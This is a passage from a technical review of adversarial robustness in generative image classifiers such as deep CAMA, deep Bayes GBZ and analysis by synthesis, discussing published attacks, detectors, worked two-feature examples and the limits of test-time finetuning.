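$$p(y|a,x,c) = \frac{p(y|a)\,p(x|y,c)}{\sum_{y'} p(y'|a)\,p(x|y',c)}.$$

The prediction rule no longer depends on the distribution of C, so it remains correct when someone shifts C and X changes in response, as long as the model has learned $p(x|y,c)$ perfectly. An ordinary network that receives A, C and X as one list of inputs lacks this protection. In the experiment, its accuracy fell drastically as the shift in C grew, while deep CAMA without finetuning held up much better.

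M is meant to handle direct shifts of X. On these shifts, Deep CAMA was again more robust than the ordinary network before finetuning, and finetuning made it more robust still without hurting performance on clean data. The pattern was the same under FGSM and PGD attacks, which were also static and were restricted to X and C.

These results assume that the graph is right. Deep CAMA was also tested with wrong graphs, for example ones that treated some of the measurements X as members of C. Its accuracy under manipulation fell only a little when one variable was swapped between the two groups, but significantly when more were swapped. It still beat the ordinary network as long as the mistakes were few.

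### Later tests of deep CAMA

No adaptive evaluation of the finetuning seems to have appeared since 2020. Surveys such as *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) mention the MNIST result. Other researchers have used deep CAMA as a baseline, but the experiments they describe leave out the finetuning.

The most careful of these is *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* by Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023). They kept the original architecture, trained it with shifted images, and ran seven white-box attack configurations based on FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. On MNIST, accuracy averaged 81.8% across the attacks, compared with 95.6% on clean digits. Another causal model without adversarial training, CaaM, fell from 99.6% to 18.3%, so the generative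 model had real robustness before any finetuning. But CausalAdv, which trains on PGD examples, kept 97.4% accuracy. These tests can't confirm deep CAMA's results at larger budgets, because their ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, about an eighth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST.

Ness and colleagues' results are also relevant to a concern of the NeurIPS meta-reviewer, who suspected that deep CAMA might look robust because its clean accuracy is low. On CIFAR-10, deep CAMA scored 35.1% on clean images and 23.3% on average under attack. It lost about a third of its accuracy while CausalAdv lost 44%, but CausalAdv still labelled 45.4% of the attacked images correctly, nearly twice as many. Comparing relative losses therefore makes a weak classifier look more robust than it is. The concern is weaker on MNIST, where deep CAMA's clean accuracy was within about four points of the other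 models'.

Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, also found clean accuracy below 50% for deep CAMA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 92% by giving a similar generative classifier both the image and features from a pretrained image network. This hybrid keeps the variable M and trains with m = 0, then samples m at prediction time from an encoder that does not appear in the training objective. Clean training also leaves deep CAMA's encoder for M untrained, but finetuning then trains it. Zhao and colleagues describe no finetuning, and under 30-step PGD their model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still above 80% at ε = 0.05 and about 50% at ε = 0.1. They give the norm as ℓ2, for which the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5.

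## The CIFAR-binary test, where a large attack defeats the finetuning

Zhang, Zhang and Li tested deep CAMA on only two kinds of photographs, airplanes and frogs, which are two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. An appendix to *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* reports the experiment and explains that they chose this more manageable task because classifiers built entirely on VAEs label fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Li and colleagues had already used the task, called CIFAR-binary. Each class has 1,000 test images, so one percentage point corresponds to 20 images. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

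### The experiment

Zhang, Zhang and Li trained deep CAMA on clean photographs and on copies with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The networks attached to M learned something about pixel noise from these copies, which they had barely done before the MNIST attack tests.

The attacks were again FGSM and PGD at several budgets, and the finetuning again used all the attacked images. Before finetuning, deep CAMA was already much more accurate under attack than an ordinary convolutional network. In most cases, finetuning raised its accuracy under attack by another 5 to 8 points, or roughly 100 to 160 more images classified correctly, and clean accuracy did not fall. The exception was PGD at ε = 0.2, which also fooled the finetuned model.

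According to the appendix, finetuning still helped "in other cases", which seems to include FGSM. If FGSM also ran at ε = 0.2, the direction of the perturbation must matter as well as its size, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget.

The gains are much smaller than the 20 to 40 points on MNIST. Zhang, Zhang and Li conjecture that a better generative model of natural images would improve robustness further. That is plausible, but besides using photographs, the CIFAR-binary test added noisy training copies and changed the decoder's network for M from four layers of 500 units to two layers of 1,000.

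A change to the encoders could matter more. The encoder for Z had its own convolutional layers on MNIST, but on CIFAR-binary it shares those of the encoder for M, which finetuning updates. The paper does not specify whether the shared layers were frozen during finetuning. If they were not, finetuning also altered the image features from which the model infers style, and M and Z are less separate than the causal argument suggests.

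Training on noise probably prepared the model poorly for PGD, although the noise was not small. Suppose a linear score weights each of an image's 3,072 values by the same amount $w$, with mixed signs. Independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}\,w$, or about $5.5w$. An attack that moves every value by 0.2 in the harmful direction shifts it by $0.2 \times 3072\,w$, or about $614w$. Deep CAMA isn't linear, but the comparison shows how little a model can learn about an attack from noise of similar size.

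### The cost in clean accuracy

Deep CAMA labelled 88.85% of the 2,000 clean test images correctly (223 errors), compared with 95.60% (88 errors) for the discriminative network.

This gap came from choosing a generative classifier. Finetuning did not cause it, since accuracy on clean images was no worse afterwards. The extra variable M does not seem to be the cause either, because deep CAMA's clean accuracy was on par with that of Li and colleagues' generative classifiers, which have no M. The exact loss from this choice is less certain, because the discriminative network had twice as many channels and the paper does not report whether it also trained on noisy images.

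For a defender, this means that switching off the finetuning when no attack is under way would not recover the missing 6.75 points.

### A two-feature example

Zhang, Zhang and Li do not investigate why PGD at ε = 0.2 succeeds. A made-up classifier small enough to solve by hand suggests some possible reasons. It has two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and two features:

$$x_1 = 2y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.2y + m + n_2.$$

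The noise $n_1$ has variance 1 and $n_2$ has variance 0.01. The variable $m$ represents tampering, as M does in deep CAMA, and is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. Training on clean data makes $s^2$ equal to 0, and finetuning refits it.

On clean data the features are equally informative, and each alone would give 97.7% accuracy. But the class averages are 4 apart in $x_1$ and only 0.4 apart in $x_2$, so a small change can ruin $x_2$ while hardly affecting $x_1$. $x_1$ is like the overall shape of an object, and $x_2$ is like a fine texture.

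Bayes' rule gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels:

$$\log\frac{p(y=1|x)}{p(y=-1|x)} = 4x_1 + \frac{0.4\,x_2}{0.01+s^2}.$$

With $s^2 = 0$, the weight on $x_2$ is 40. For an input with $y = 1$, the log-odds average $8 + 8 = 16$, and clean accuracy is 99.8%.

Now an attacker moves both features by 0.5 against the true label. The average of $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1.5, and the average of $x_2$ falls from 0.2 to −0.3, past the other class's normal value of −0.2. The log-odds average $6 - 12 = -6$, and accuracy drops to 14%.

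If the defender knew the labels, the best refitted value of $s^2$ would be ε², because the attack has moved every $x_2$ by ε from the value the model predicts. Setting $s^2 = 0.25$ reduces the weight on $x_2$ from 40 to about 1.5. This restores accuracy under attack to 92% and lowers clean accuracy to 98.1%. The table gives the same calculation for other budgets.

| ε | Attacked, before refitting | Attacked, after refitting with $s^2 = ε^2$ | Clean, after refitting | Limit for any $s^2$, Φ(2 − ε) |
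|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.4% | 91.7% | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 82.1% | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 48.2% | 97.8% | 50.0% |

The last column follows from a short argument. If $w$ is the weight on $x_2$, accuracy under this attack is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{4(2-\epsilon) + w(0.2-\epsilon)}{\sqrt{16+0.01w^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Once ε exceeds 0.2, $x_2$ points to the wrong class on average, and any positive weight on it lowers accuracy. Raising $s^2$ moves the weight towards zero but never below it. The most that refitting can do is to ignore $x_2$, which leaves $x_1$ and an accuracy of Φ(2 − ε). At ε = 2 the attack has erased the difference between the classes in $x_1$ too, and the classifier is guessing.

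So this kind of finetuning can discount a fragile feature, but it can't restore the feature's evidence once an attack has reversed it. A negative weight on $x_2$ would work very well against this attack, because the reversed feature still reveals the class. But it would mislabel clean inputs, and an attacker who knew about it would attack differently. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the best accuracy that any classifier can reach on two normally distributed classes when the attacker may choose the worst change within the budget. For these two features and budgets from 0.2 to 2, their theorem gives the same Φ(2 − ε). They write that features smaller than the budget "can be completely erased". Here the attacker erases $x_2$ by moving it 0.2 towards the other class, so that its sign no longer helps to identify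 the class.

Finetuning has an easier task in the example than it had on CIFAR-binary, because the example's model is exactly right about clean data and tampering enters in one known place. Finetuning also slightly lowers clean accuracy in the example. No such drop appeared in the experiment, perhaps because deep CAMA infers a separate m for each image and keeps some clean data in the finetuning objective.

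### When finetuning reinforces the wrong label

The values in the table assume that the defender knows the labels, but Deep CAMA has to finetune without them. In the two-feature example at ε = 0.5, its unlabelled objective gives $s^2 \approx 0.22$ and 91.5% accuracy when applied to a large batch. This is almost as good as with labels, even though the classifier initially mislabels 86% of the inputs. This works because $x_1$ still favours the true class in enough of the inputs, and as $s^2$ grows, $x_1$ has more influence on how the rest are classified.

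Finetuning on a single input can fail to correct it. Suppose an attacked input from class $y = 1$ has $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = -0.3$. The log-odds are −10, so the classifier is almost certain of the wrong label. Under that label $x_2$ should be near −0.2, and −0.3 is within one standard deviation of that. The value of $x_2$ is therefore plausible under the wrong label without any tampering, and gradient steps starting from $s^2 = 0$ barely change $s^2$. The objective has a higher maximum at about $s^2 = 0.19$, where the classifier would choose the correct label, but small steps don't reach it. The value of $s^2$ fitted to the whole batch does correct this input.

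An attacker can exploit this on whole batches too. With a budget of 2, moving both features by the full amount leaves 48% accuracy after refitting. Moving $x_1$ by 2 but $x_2$ by only 0.4 leaves about 39% after refitting without labels. The smaller change does more damage because it moves $x_2$ exactly to where it would be for the other class, and the refitted model still gives $x_2$ too much weight.

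Unlabelled data can make a classifier worse even without an attacker, as Liu, Zachariah and colleagues (2018) note in *Reliable Semi-Supervised Learning when Labels are Missing at Random*. They blame restrictive assumptions about the unlabelled inputs, which also make the classifier's estimated chance of error too low.

It is unclear how much of the CIFAR-binary failure comes from this, because the appendix does not report how confident deep CAMA was in its wrong labels. Finetuning the same networks on the attacked images with their true labels would help to find out. If accuracy at ε = 0.2 then recovered on other images from the same attack, the missing labels would be the likely problem. Otherwise, either the networks attached to M can't represent the perturbation or the attack has removed the evidence the model relies on.

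### Perturbations that depend on the label

Deep CAMA handled shifted digits much better than it handled the large PGD attack. One difference is that PGD, unlike a shift, depends on the label. It pushes images of airplanes towards "frog" and images of frogs towards "airplane".

Suppose someone adds 0.5 to $x_2$ for every input. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only $x_2$ falls from 97.7% to about 50%, because it now assigns nearly every input to class 1. But the average of $x_2$ over a large batch has also moved from 0 to 0.5, and subtracting that average restores the original accuracy without any labels.

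Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, work out when such recentring is worthwhile. With class averages at $\pm\mu$, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs, it beats leaving the classifier alone once the shift exceeds approximately

$$\delta_c(n) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For $x_2$ and 100 inputs this is about 0.022. Below that, the error in estimating the average does more harm than the shift.

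Suppose instead that an attacker moves $x_2$ by 0.4 against each input's true label. Class 1 moves from 0.2 to −0.2, and the other class moves the opposite way. The two classes swap places, so the distribution of $x_2$ over the whole batch is unchanged. No amount of unlabelled data about $x_2$ alone would reveal the attack. Jhawar and Wang prove that if two situations produce the same unlabelled evidence but require different responses, and both are equally likely, any rule for choosing between the responses is wrong at least half the time. They apply this to choosing an adaptation method, but the same argument applies to a defender deciding whether to reverse the meaning of $x_2$.

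The other feature can resolve the ambiguity. On clean data $x_1$ and $x_2$ tend to rise together, but after the swap one tends to fall as the other rises. Refitting worked at moderate budgets because the unlabelled data contain this evidence of the attack. The evidence disappears once the attacker can also erase $x_1$.

Work on domain adaptation, the problem of moving a classifier to data with a different distribution, has produced more general results. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020), of which Kun Zhang is also an author, notes that an unrestricted change in $p(x|y)$ is generally not identifiable from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. In other words, several different changes would fit the evidence equally well. Restrictions can help:

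- *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) shows that the change is recoverable under mild conditions if a single latent variable captures it.
- *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves identifiability when one function multiplies the density of every class. The class densities must be linearly independent, and every class must occur in the new data.

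PGD does not fit either restriction well, because its perturbation differs from image to image and deep CAMA's M has 64 dimensions on CIFAR-binary. In the swap of $x_2$, the function that would turn class 1's old density into its new one is the inverse of the function needed for the other class, so no single function works for both classes.

Correcting even a shift common to all inputs requires an assumption about the class balance. If 90% of a batch belongs to class 1, the average of $x_2$ is 0.16 without any tampering. A real shift of 0.16 in a balanced batch gives the same average. Jhawar and Wang prove that recentring helps in the balanced batch and hurts in the unbalanced one. A model of the whole distribution uses more information than the average, and could distinguish the two cases.

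Zhang, Zhang and Li report results consistent with this account, but they did not test it on CIFAR-binary. A direct test would compare PGD with a single universal perturbation at the same ε. If label dependence is the problem, finetuning should recover much more accuracy against the universal perturbation than against PGD.

### Would people still see an airplane?

Losing to an attack counts against a defence only if the attacked image still shows its original class. Assuming the budget in the appendix is an ℓ∞ limit on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this attack's 51/255 is over six times the usual 8/255.

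Attacks can change what people see even at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the attacked CIFAR-10 test images that their best network mislabelled. The network labelled 73.71% of the attacked images correctly and got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those 2,629 images, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable. On about 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. The researchers estimate that people would label about 90% of all the attacked test images correctly. Three raters from the team are a small sample, but each was at least 21 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean originals.

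*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture where most of the audience mistook an attacked image of a house for a road, also at 8/255. The audience chose from a short list of classes, which probably made the mistake easier. The note also shows a plainly visible perturbation of 83/255, caused by a bug in other researchers' attack code. The size of the CIFAR-binary attack is between these two.

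Researchers have studied larger budgets less. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) consider 32/255 too large to matter in practice on CIFAR-10, because attacks of that size often change the class a person would see. They base this on example images, not a human study. Even at 16/255, the best network in their comparison kept only 26.6% accuracy, down from 58.0% at 8/255. Deep CAMA's failure at more than three times that budget therefore hardly sets it apart from other defences.

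How recognisable an attacked image remains also depends on the model. In examples from Addepalli and colleagues, large attacks on adversarially trained networks add visible features of another class, while attacks on ordinary networks look more like noise. They explain this with a model similar to the two-feature example, but with one feature strongly related to the label and many weakly related to it. An ordinary classifier relies on the weak features, so an attacker can fool it without changing what people notice. Deep CAMA had no adversarial training, which suggests that many of its attacked airplanes still looked like airplanes under heavy noise. However, the appendix includes no attacked photographs, and generative classifiers may behave differently from these networks.

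Addepalli and colleagues found that contrast also matters: high-contrast images keep their apparent class under large perturbations, while low-contrast images lose it sooner. If all the values in part of an image lie within a range of 0.4, an attacker with ε = 0.2 can set them all to the midpoint and leave a flat patch, which could make a pale airplane disappear completely against a hazy sky.

CIFAR-10 photographs with different labels seem to be far enough apart that a classifier could in principle withstand an attack of this size on nearly all of them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞. An attacker with ε = 0.2 could change both into the image halfway between them, and no classifier could then label both correctly. But such pairs seem to be rare. Bhagoji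 and colleagues compared 2,000 training images from each of two other CIFAR-10 classes and found no unavoidable errors until ε exceeded about 0.2. However, ℓ∞ distance is a poor guide to what people see, since one very different pixel is enough to make two photographs count as far apart.

A classifier that withstood every change of 0.2 might not be desirable, because it would have to keep answering "airplane" after a change had blended the airplane into the sky. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies this opposite error, in which an image changes class for people but the model's answer stays the same. The researchers changed a limited number of pixels in each of 100 images and showed the altered images to 40 people. For 55 of the images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. On images whose class had changed for people,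 models that were more robust to ordinary adversarial examples tended to agree with the human labels less often.

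## The deep Bayes classifier and the attack that broke it

Deep CAMA was more accurate under attack than an ordinary network even before finetuning. Much of its design comes from the deep Bayes classifiers that Yingzhen Li, who worked on both, had published with colleagues a year earlier. Deep Bayes classifiers do no optimisation at test time. They looked robust in their first tests, but a later attack cut the accuracy of the best version to below 5%.

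### How GBZ scores a label

Deep Bayes is a family of VAE-based classifiers that differ in how the image x, the label y and the latent variable z depend on one another. The most robust member was GBZ, which factorises as

$$p(x,z,y) = p(z)\,p(y|z)\,p(x|z).$$

G stands for generative and B for bottleneck, because the image and the label are connected only through z, the variable the model generates first. One decoder turns z into an image, and another, the label decoder, turns z into label probabilities. A related model, GFY, starts from the label instead and has no label decoder. Its joint distribution is $p(y)\,p(z|y)\,p(x|z,y)$.

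To classify an image, GBZ runs its encoder once for every label. For label $y_c$ it draws ten codes $z_c^k$ from the encoder's distribution and gives each a log-weight,

$$s_c^k = \log p(x|z_c^k) + \log p(y_c|z_c^k) + \log p(z_c^k) - \log q(z_c^k|x,y_c).$$

The first two terms measure how well the code reproduces the image and how well it predicts the label. The third measures how typical the code is under the prior, and the last corrects for how likely the encoder is to produce it. The label's score in the final softmax is $\log \frac{1}{10}\sum_k \exp(s_c^k)$. Classifying one digit therefore takes ten encoder runs and 100 codes.

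### The first results

Li and colleagues attacked all 10,000 MNIST test digits and 1,577 CIFAR-binary images, chosen because all their models labelled them correctly. They used 40-step PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which accumulates gradients across steps. One comparison model was a Bayesian neural network, a discriminative classifier that averages its predictions over random dropout of its units. The table gives accuracy under attack, with ℓ∞ budgets on the 0 to 1 pixel scale.

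| Classifier, attack | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.2 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-binary, ε = 0.05 | CIFAR-binary, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-binary, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ, PGD | 85.1% | 57.4% | 32.5% | 83.9% | 67.4% | 52.8% |
| GBZ, MIM | 79.6% | 27.4% | 5.6% | 71.5% | 40.4% | 17.9% |
| GFY, PGD | 79.7% | 27.4% | 5.6% | 67.9% | 25.8% | 4.1% |
| GFY, MIM | 80.8% | 30.1% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 16.5% | 2.3% |
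| Bayesian network, PGD | 83.2% | 12.0% | 0.5% | 19.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Bayesian network, MIM | 82.0% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 18.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

GBZ's clean accuracy was 97.45% on MNIST and 89.35% on CIFAR-binary, where the Bayesian network reached 97.00%.

GBZ is far ahead under PGD, but on MNIST, MIM removes most of that lead, even though it is closely related to PGD and no more effective against GFY. A likely reason is that GBZ draws new codes at every step, and MIM averages out some of this sampling noise by accumulating gradients. A result in an appendix supports this explanation. A version of PGD that accounted for the random codes lowered GBZ's accuracy at ε = 0.2 from 57.4% to 35.5%.

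Li and colleagues also checked whether the gradients were misleading. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores at nearby inputs, left GBZ with 79.0% accuracy on 1,000 digits at ε = 0.3, compared with 29.7% under PGD. Adversarial examples made on substitute networks also did less damage than PGD. Li and colleagues concluded that masked gradients were unlikely to explain the robustness. These results are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because both kinds of attack could easily fail against a classifier that has real adversarial examples. SPSA, for instance, relies on small differences between scores, which noise in the scores can swamp.

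Fully generative versions such as GFY stayed below 50% clean accuracy on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, so Li and colleagues trained GBZ to model features from VGG16, a pretrained discriminative network, instead of the images themselves. This brought clean accuracy to about 90%. With features from a middle layer, GBZ was 61.1% accurate under PGD at ε = 0.01 and 24.2% at 0.05, compared with 18.8% and 0.0% for VGG16 alone.

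### Rejecting unlikely inputs

A classifier that models images can also refuse to label the improbable ones. *PixelDefend* (2017) tested the idea with a separate generative model and found that several standard attacks on CIFAR-10 left images with unusually low likelihoods. Deep Bayes needs no second model, because the label scores already contain the likelihoods. Li and colleagues tried three detectors:

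- Marginal detection rejects an image if $\log p(x)$ is too low.
- Logit detection rejects it if $\log p(x,\hat{y})$ is too low for the predicted label $\hat{y}$.
- KL detection rejects it if the output probabilities differ too much from the average for training images of the predicted class. It doesn't use the likelihood, so it also works for discriminative classifiers.

Each detection threshold was set to reject 5% of clean training images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, logit detection caught 99.9% of the MIM attacks that had fooled GBZ. On CIFAR-binary at ε = 0.1 it caught only 25.1%, although the perturbations were visible.

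Those attacks were not designed to evade the detector. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) showed that optimising for misclassification and likelihood together could produce misclassified images to which the density model assigned a higher likelihood than the originals. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on GBZ, adding a penalty with weight λ for exceeding the detector's threshold. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut the detection rate from 90.7% to 11.5%, but accuracy rose from 35.5% to 90.5%. They took this as evidence that the attack could not defeat the classifier and the detector at the same time.

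The results are less reassuring at intermediate values of λ. At λ = 1, GBZ mislabelled 28.8% of the digits and logit detection missed 77.6% of those, so about 22% of all the digits were mislabelled and undetected. An attacker who could choose λ separately for each digit would do at least as well.

Experiments by Fetaya and colleagues suggest why likelihood is more useful for digits than for photographs. They blended pairs of images from different classes and checked whether a generative classifier rejected any of the blends. For MNIST, only 0.5% of the pairs stayed above the likelihood threshold all the way from one image to the other. For CIFAR-10, every pair did, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject about a fifth of the real test images. The CIFAR-10 blends were on average slightly more likely than real photographs. The result was the same for MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds,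 which the classifier still labelled with 98% accuracy. So likelihood can be useless for detection even when the classes are easy to tell apart, because it depends mostly on the background.

### The re-evaluation

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released GBZ models with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where they targeted the version built on VGG features. They were suspicious partly because the original attacks had not reduced accuracy to zero even at unreasonably large budgets. Running PGD for longer and drawing more codes did not help at first. Then they tried random perturbations, normally a weak attack, and a few thousand tries per digit brought the MNIST model's accuracy below 50%.

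The attack's success mostly did not depend on the perturbations. When they submitted the same unmodified test digit repeatedly, the model mislabelled it 5 to 10% of the time, only because it had drawn different codes. They do not explain why this is higher than the 2.55% error rate in the original paper. An attacker could resubmit an image until the model mislabelled it. With a 5% chance each time, 14 attempts give better than even odds of success.

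To find adversarial examples that worked reliably, they compared the four terms of the score across labels. Only the label loss, $-\log p(y_c|z)$, varied much from one label to another. This is expected for GBZ because its encoder receives the label but its image decoder does not, so the encoder can supply a code that reproduces the image about equally well whichever label it is given. They therefore used PGD to raise the label loss for the true class, with 100 codes instead of ten, which is a form of EoT. The attack reduced accuracy to below 5% on both datasets when the defence used its original ten codes.

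This attack did not target a detector, yet KL detection, which they chose as the best of the three, caught only 20% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Minimising the KL divergence directly was expensive and did not work. What worked was to imitate a clean image $x_t$ from another class. On CIFAR-10 they searched for an image within the budget that minimised

$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

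where Φ(x) stands for the VGG features. The attack fooled the classifier and the detector every time. The generative part of this model receives only the features, so once they match, any likelihood computed from them will look normal as well. A better density model on top of the same features would not fix this.

On MNIST, each adversarial example fooled the classifier and the KL detector about 90% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed to check whether sampling noise explained the failures. This did not affect the model's accuracy, and the attack then succeeded on every digit. They did not report attacks on marginal or logit detection for MNIST, so their result does not show how well likelihood-based detection resists attack on that dataset.

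### Where the noise comes from

The noise in GBZ's scores is a direct consequence of amortised inference. Exponentiating a log-weight gives

$$\exp(s_c^k) = \frac{p(x,z_c^k,y_c)}{q(z_c^k|x,y_c)} = p(x,y_c)\,\frac{p(z_c^k|x,y_c)}{q(z_c^k|x,y_c)}.$$

If the encoder's distribution q matched the true distribution of z exactly, the last ratio would always be 1 and a single code would give the exact score. All the variation between codes therefore comes from the encoder's error. Training uses only correctly labelled images, but classifying a digit requires running the encoder with nine wrong labels as well. The encoder's error could therefore be largest for the wrong labels' scores, which the correct label's score has to beat.

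As a made-up example, suppose there are two labels, the log-weights for each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 nats, and the correct label's true score is 5 nats higher. With ten codes, the largest weight dominates each average, so the scores fluctuate by nearly 3 nats and the classifier picks the wrong label about 9% of the time. With 100 codes, this falls to about 2%. These fluctuations also affect the gradients that PGD follows.

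Li and colleagues had included the Bayesian network partly to control for randomness, and *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* repeats their conclusion that sampling does not explain the advantage of generative classifiers. But the control matches GBZ only in that both use sampling. The Bayesian network averages probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, while GBZ averages exponentials of log-weights that can differ by many nats, so ten samples may be plenty for the Bayesian network but far too few for GBZ.

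Fixing the seed is an easy way to find out. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had recommended it because, if an attack still fails with the randomness switched off, the attack is probably broken. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that, for every randomised defence it studied, a deterministic version was no less robust. The same is true of GBZ.

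Sampling noise made GBZ harder to attack with PGD, but removing it would not make the classifier robust. The models of Fetaya and colleagues compute their likelihoods exactly, without sampling, and the boundary attack still defeated them on CIFAR-10. Using more codes, or searching for good codes for each image, would give a more accurate estimate of the likelihoods the model assigns, but those likelihoods can still favour the wrong class.

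### Does the attack carry over to deep CAMA?

Tramèr and colleagues left it to readers to transfer their attacks to other generative classifiers. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* appeared later the same year and does not cite their re-evaluation.

The simplest attack doesn't apply directly to deep CAMA, which has no label decoder p(y|z) and so no label loss to single out. The label goes into the image decoder instead, and the differences between classes have to come from the reconstruction, prior and encoder terms. An attacker would need to raise the loss on the whole score, using enough codes to average out the noise. Matching the internal features of an image from another class would also be worth trying, since it doesn't require a label decoder.

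The missing decoder can't be counted as protection, because GFY has none either and ordinary PGD reduced it to 5.6% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Without M, deep CAMA would be a version of GFY in which z doesn't depend on the label. Attacks also transferred between these models to some extent. About 70% of the MNIST digits that fooled GBZ under MIM at ε = 0.3 also fooled GFY. Neither result involves M or finetuning, though, so they are only a rough guide to deep CAMA.

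The noise problem may well affect deep CAMA too, because it also relies on an encoder and a limited number of codes. Finetuning could reduce the noise, because raising the ELBO tends to bring the encoder closer to the true distribution of the latent variables, which makes the scores steadier. Some of deep CAMA's gain on attacked digits could therefore come from less noisy scores rather than from learning what the attack looks like. Classifying the same digits several times before and after finetuning, then repeating both tests with many more codes, would help to separate these two effects.

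Later work has not continued the exercise for this line of models. Zhao and colleagues still used GBZ on VGG features as a robust baseline in 2024, but attacked it only with FGSM and PGD. Their own hybrid method models both the original image and the features, so an attacker who matched the features might still have to account for the pixels.

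## Analysis by synthesis, which searches for a latent code for each class

Deep CAMA and the deep Bayes classifiers use an encoder to infer the latent variables of a new image. Analysis by synthesis (ABS) instead discards its encoder after training and searches for the best latent code under each class, keeping all network weights fixed. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. On digits, ABS resisted ℓ2 attacks unusually well, but a standard ℓ∞ attack defeated its plain version almost completely.

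### Why ABS drops the encoder

Classifying by search is slightly older than ABS. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) trained a separate image generator for each digit and chose the label whose generator could produce the closest match to the test image in ℓ2 distance. To find each generator's closest match, it tried random codes and refined the best one with an optimiser. The method labelled 97.81% of MNIST correctly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. It labelled 98.35% correctly with VAEs, using the encoder's guess instead of a search.

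Wang and colleagues tested their classifiers on characters from other alphabets, not on adversarial examples. An ordinary network gave its maximum confidence to 5,644 images, and 343 of these were such characters, so no confidence threshold could have screened them out. The generative classifier's error rate fell to zero when it could abstain on enough of its least confident cases.

An encoder's estimate is therefore good enough for clean digits, but an attacker can fool the encoder because it is a feedforward network. Suppose an altered 4 makes the encoder for fours output a poor code. The decoder then produces a four that doesn't match the image, and the correct class gets a low score even though another code would reproduce the image well. A search can find that code regardless of the encoder's output. Schott and colleagues say they use the encoder only in training because of this vulnerability.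 However, they report no attacks on a version that uses the encoder at test time, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of the search from that of the generative model.

### The search

ABS consists of ten VAEs with eight latent dimensions each, and each VAE trains on the images of one digit. If $G_c(z)$ is the image that the decoder for class $c$ produces from code $z$, the score of that class is, up to a constant,

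$$\ell_c^*(x) = \max_z \left[-\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2\right].$$

The first term penalises codes that are unusual under the prior, and is what remains of the KL term in the ELBO when the width of $q$ is fixed. The second penalises the difference between the reconstruction and the image, where σ is the decoder's noise level. Deep Bayes averages over ten random codes, and the resulting sampling noise made GBZ's scores fluctuate. ABS avoids this noise by evaluating a single optimised code.

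For each class, ABS decodes 8,000 random codes, takes the best as its starting point and improves it with 50 steps of Adam, a gradient-based optimiser. It then compares the ten optimised bounds. Starting from the best random code makes the search less likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum, and this works because the latent space has only eight dimensions. A grid of 8,000 points in that space has about three values per dimension. An equally fine grid in the 64 dimensions of deep CAMA's M on CIFAR-binary would need more than $10^{30}$ points.

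The scores become probabilities through a modified softmax,

$$p(c|x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_c^*(x)} + \eta}{\sum_k \left(e^{\alpha \ell_k^*(x)} + \eta\right)},$$

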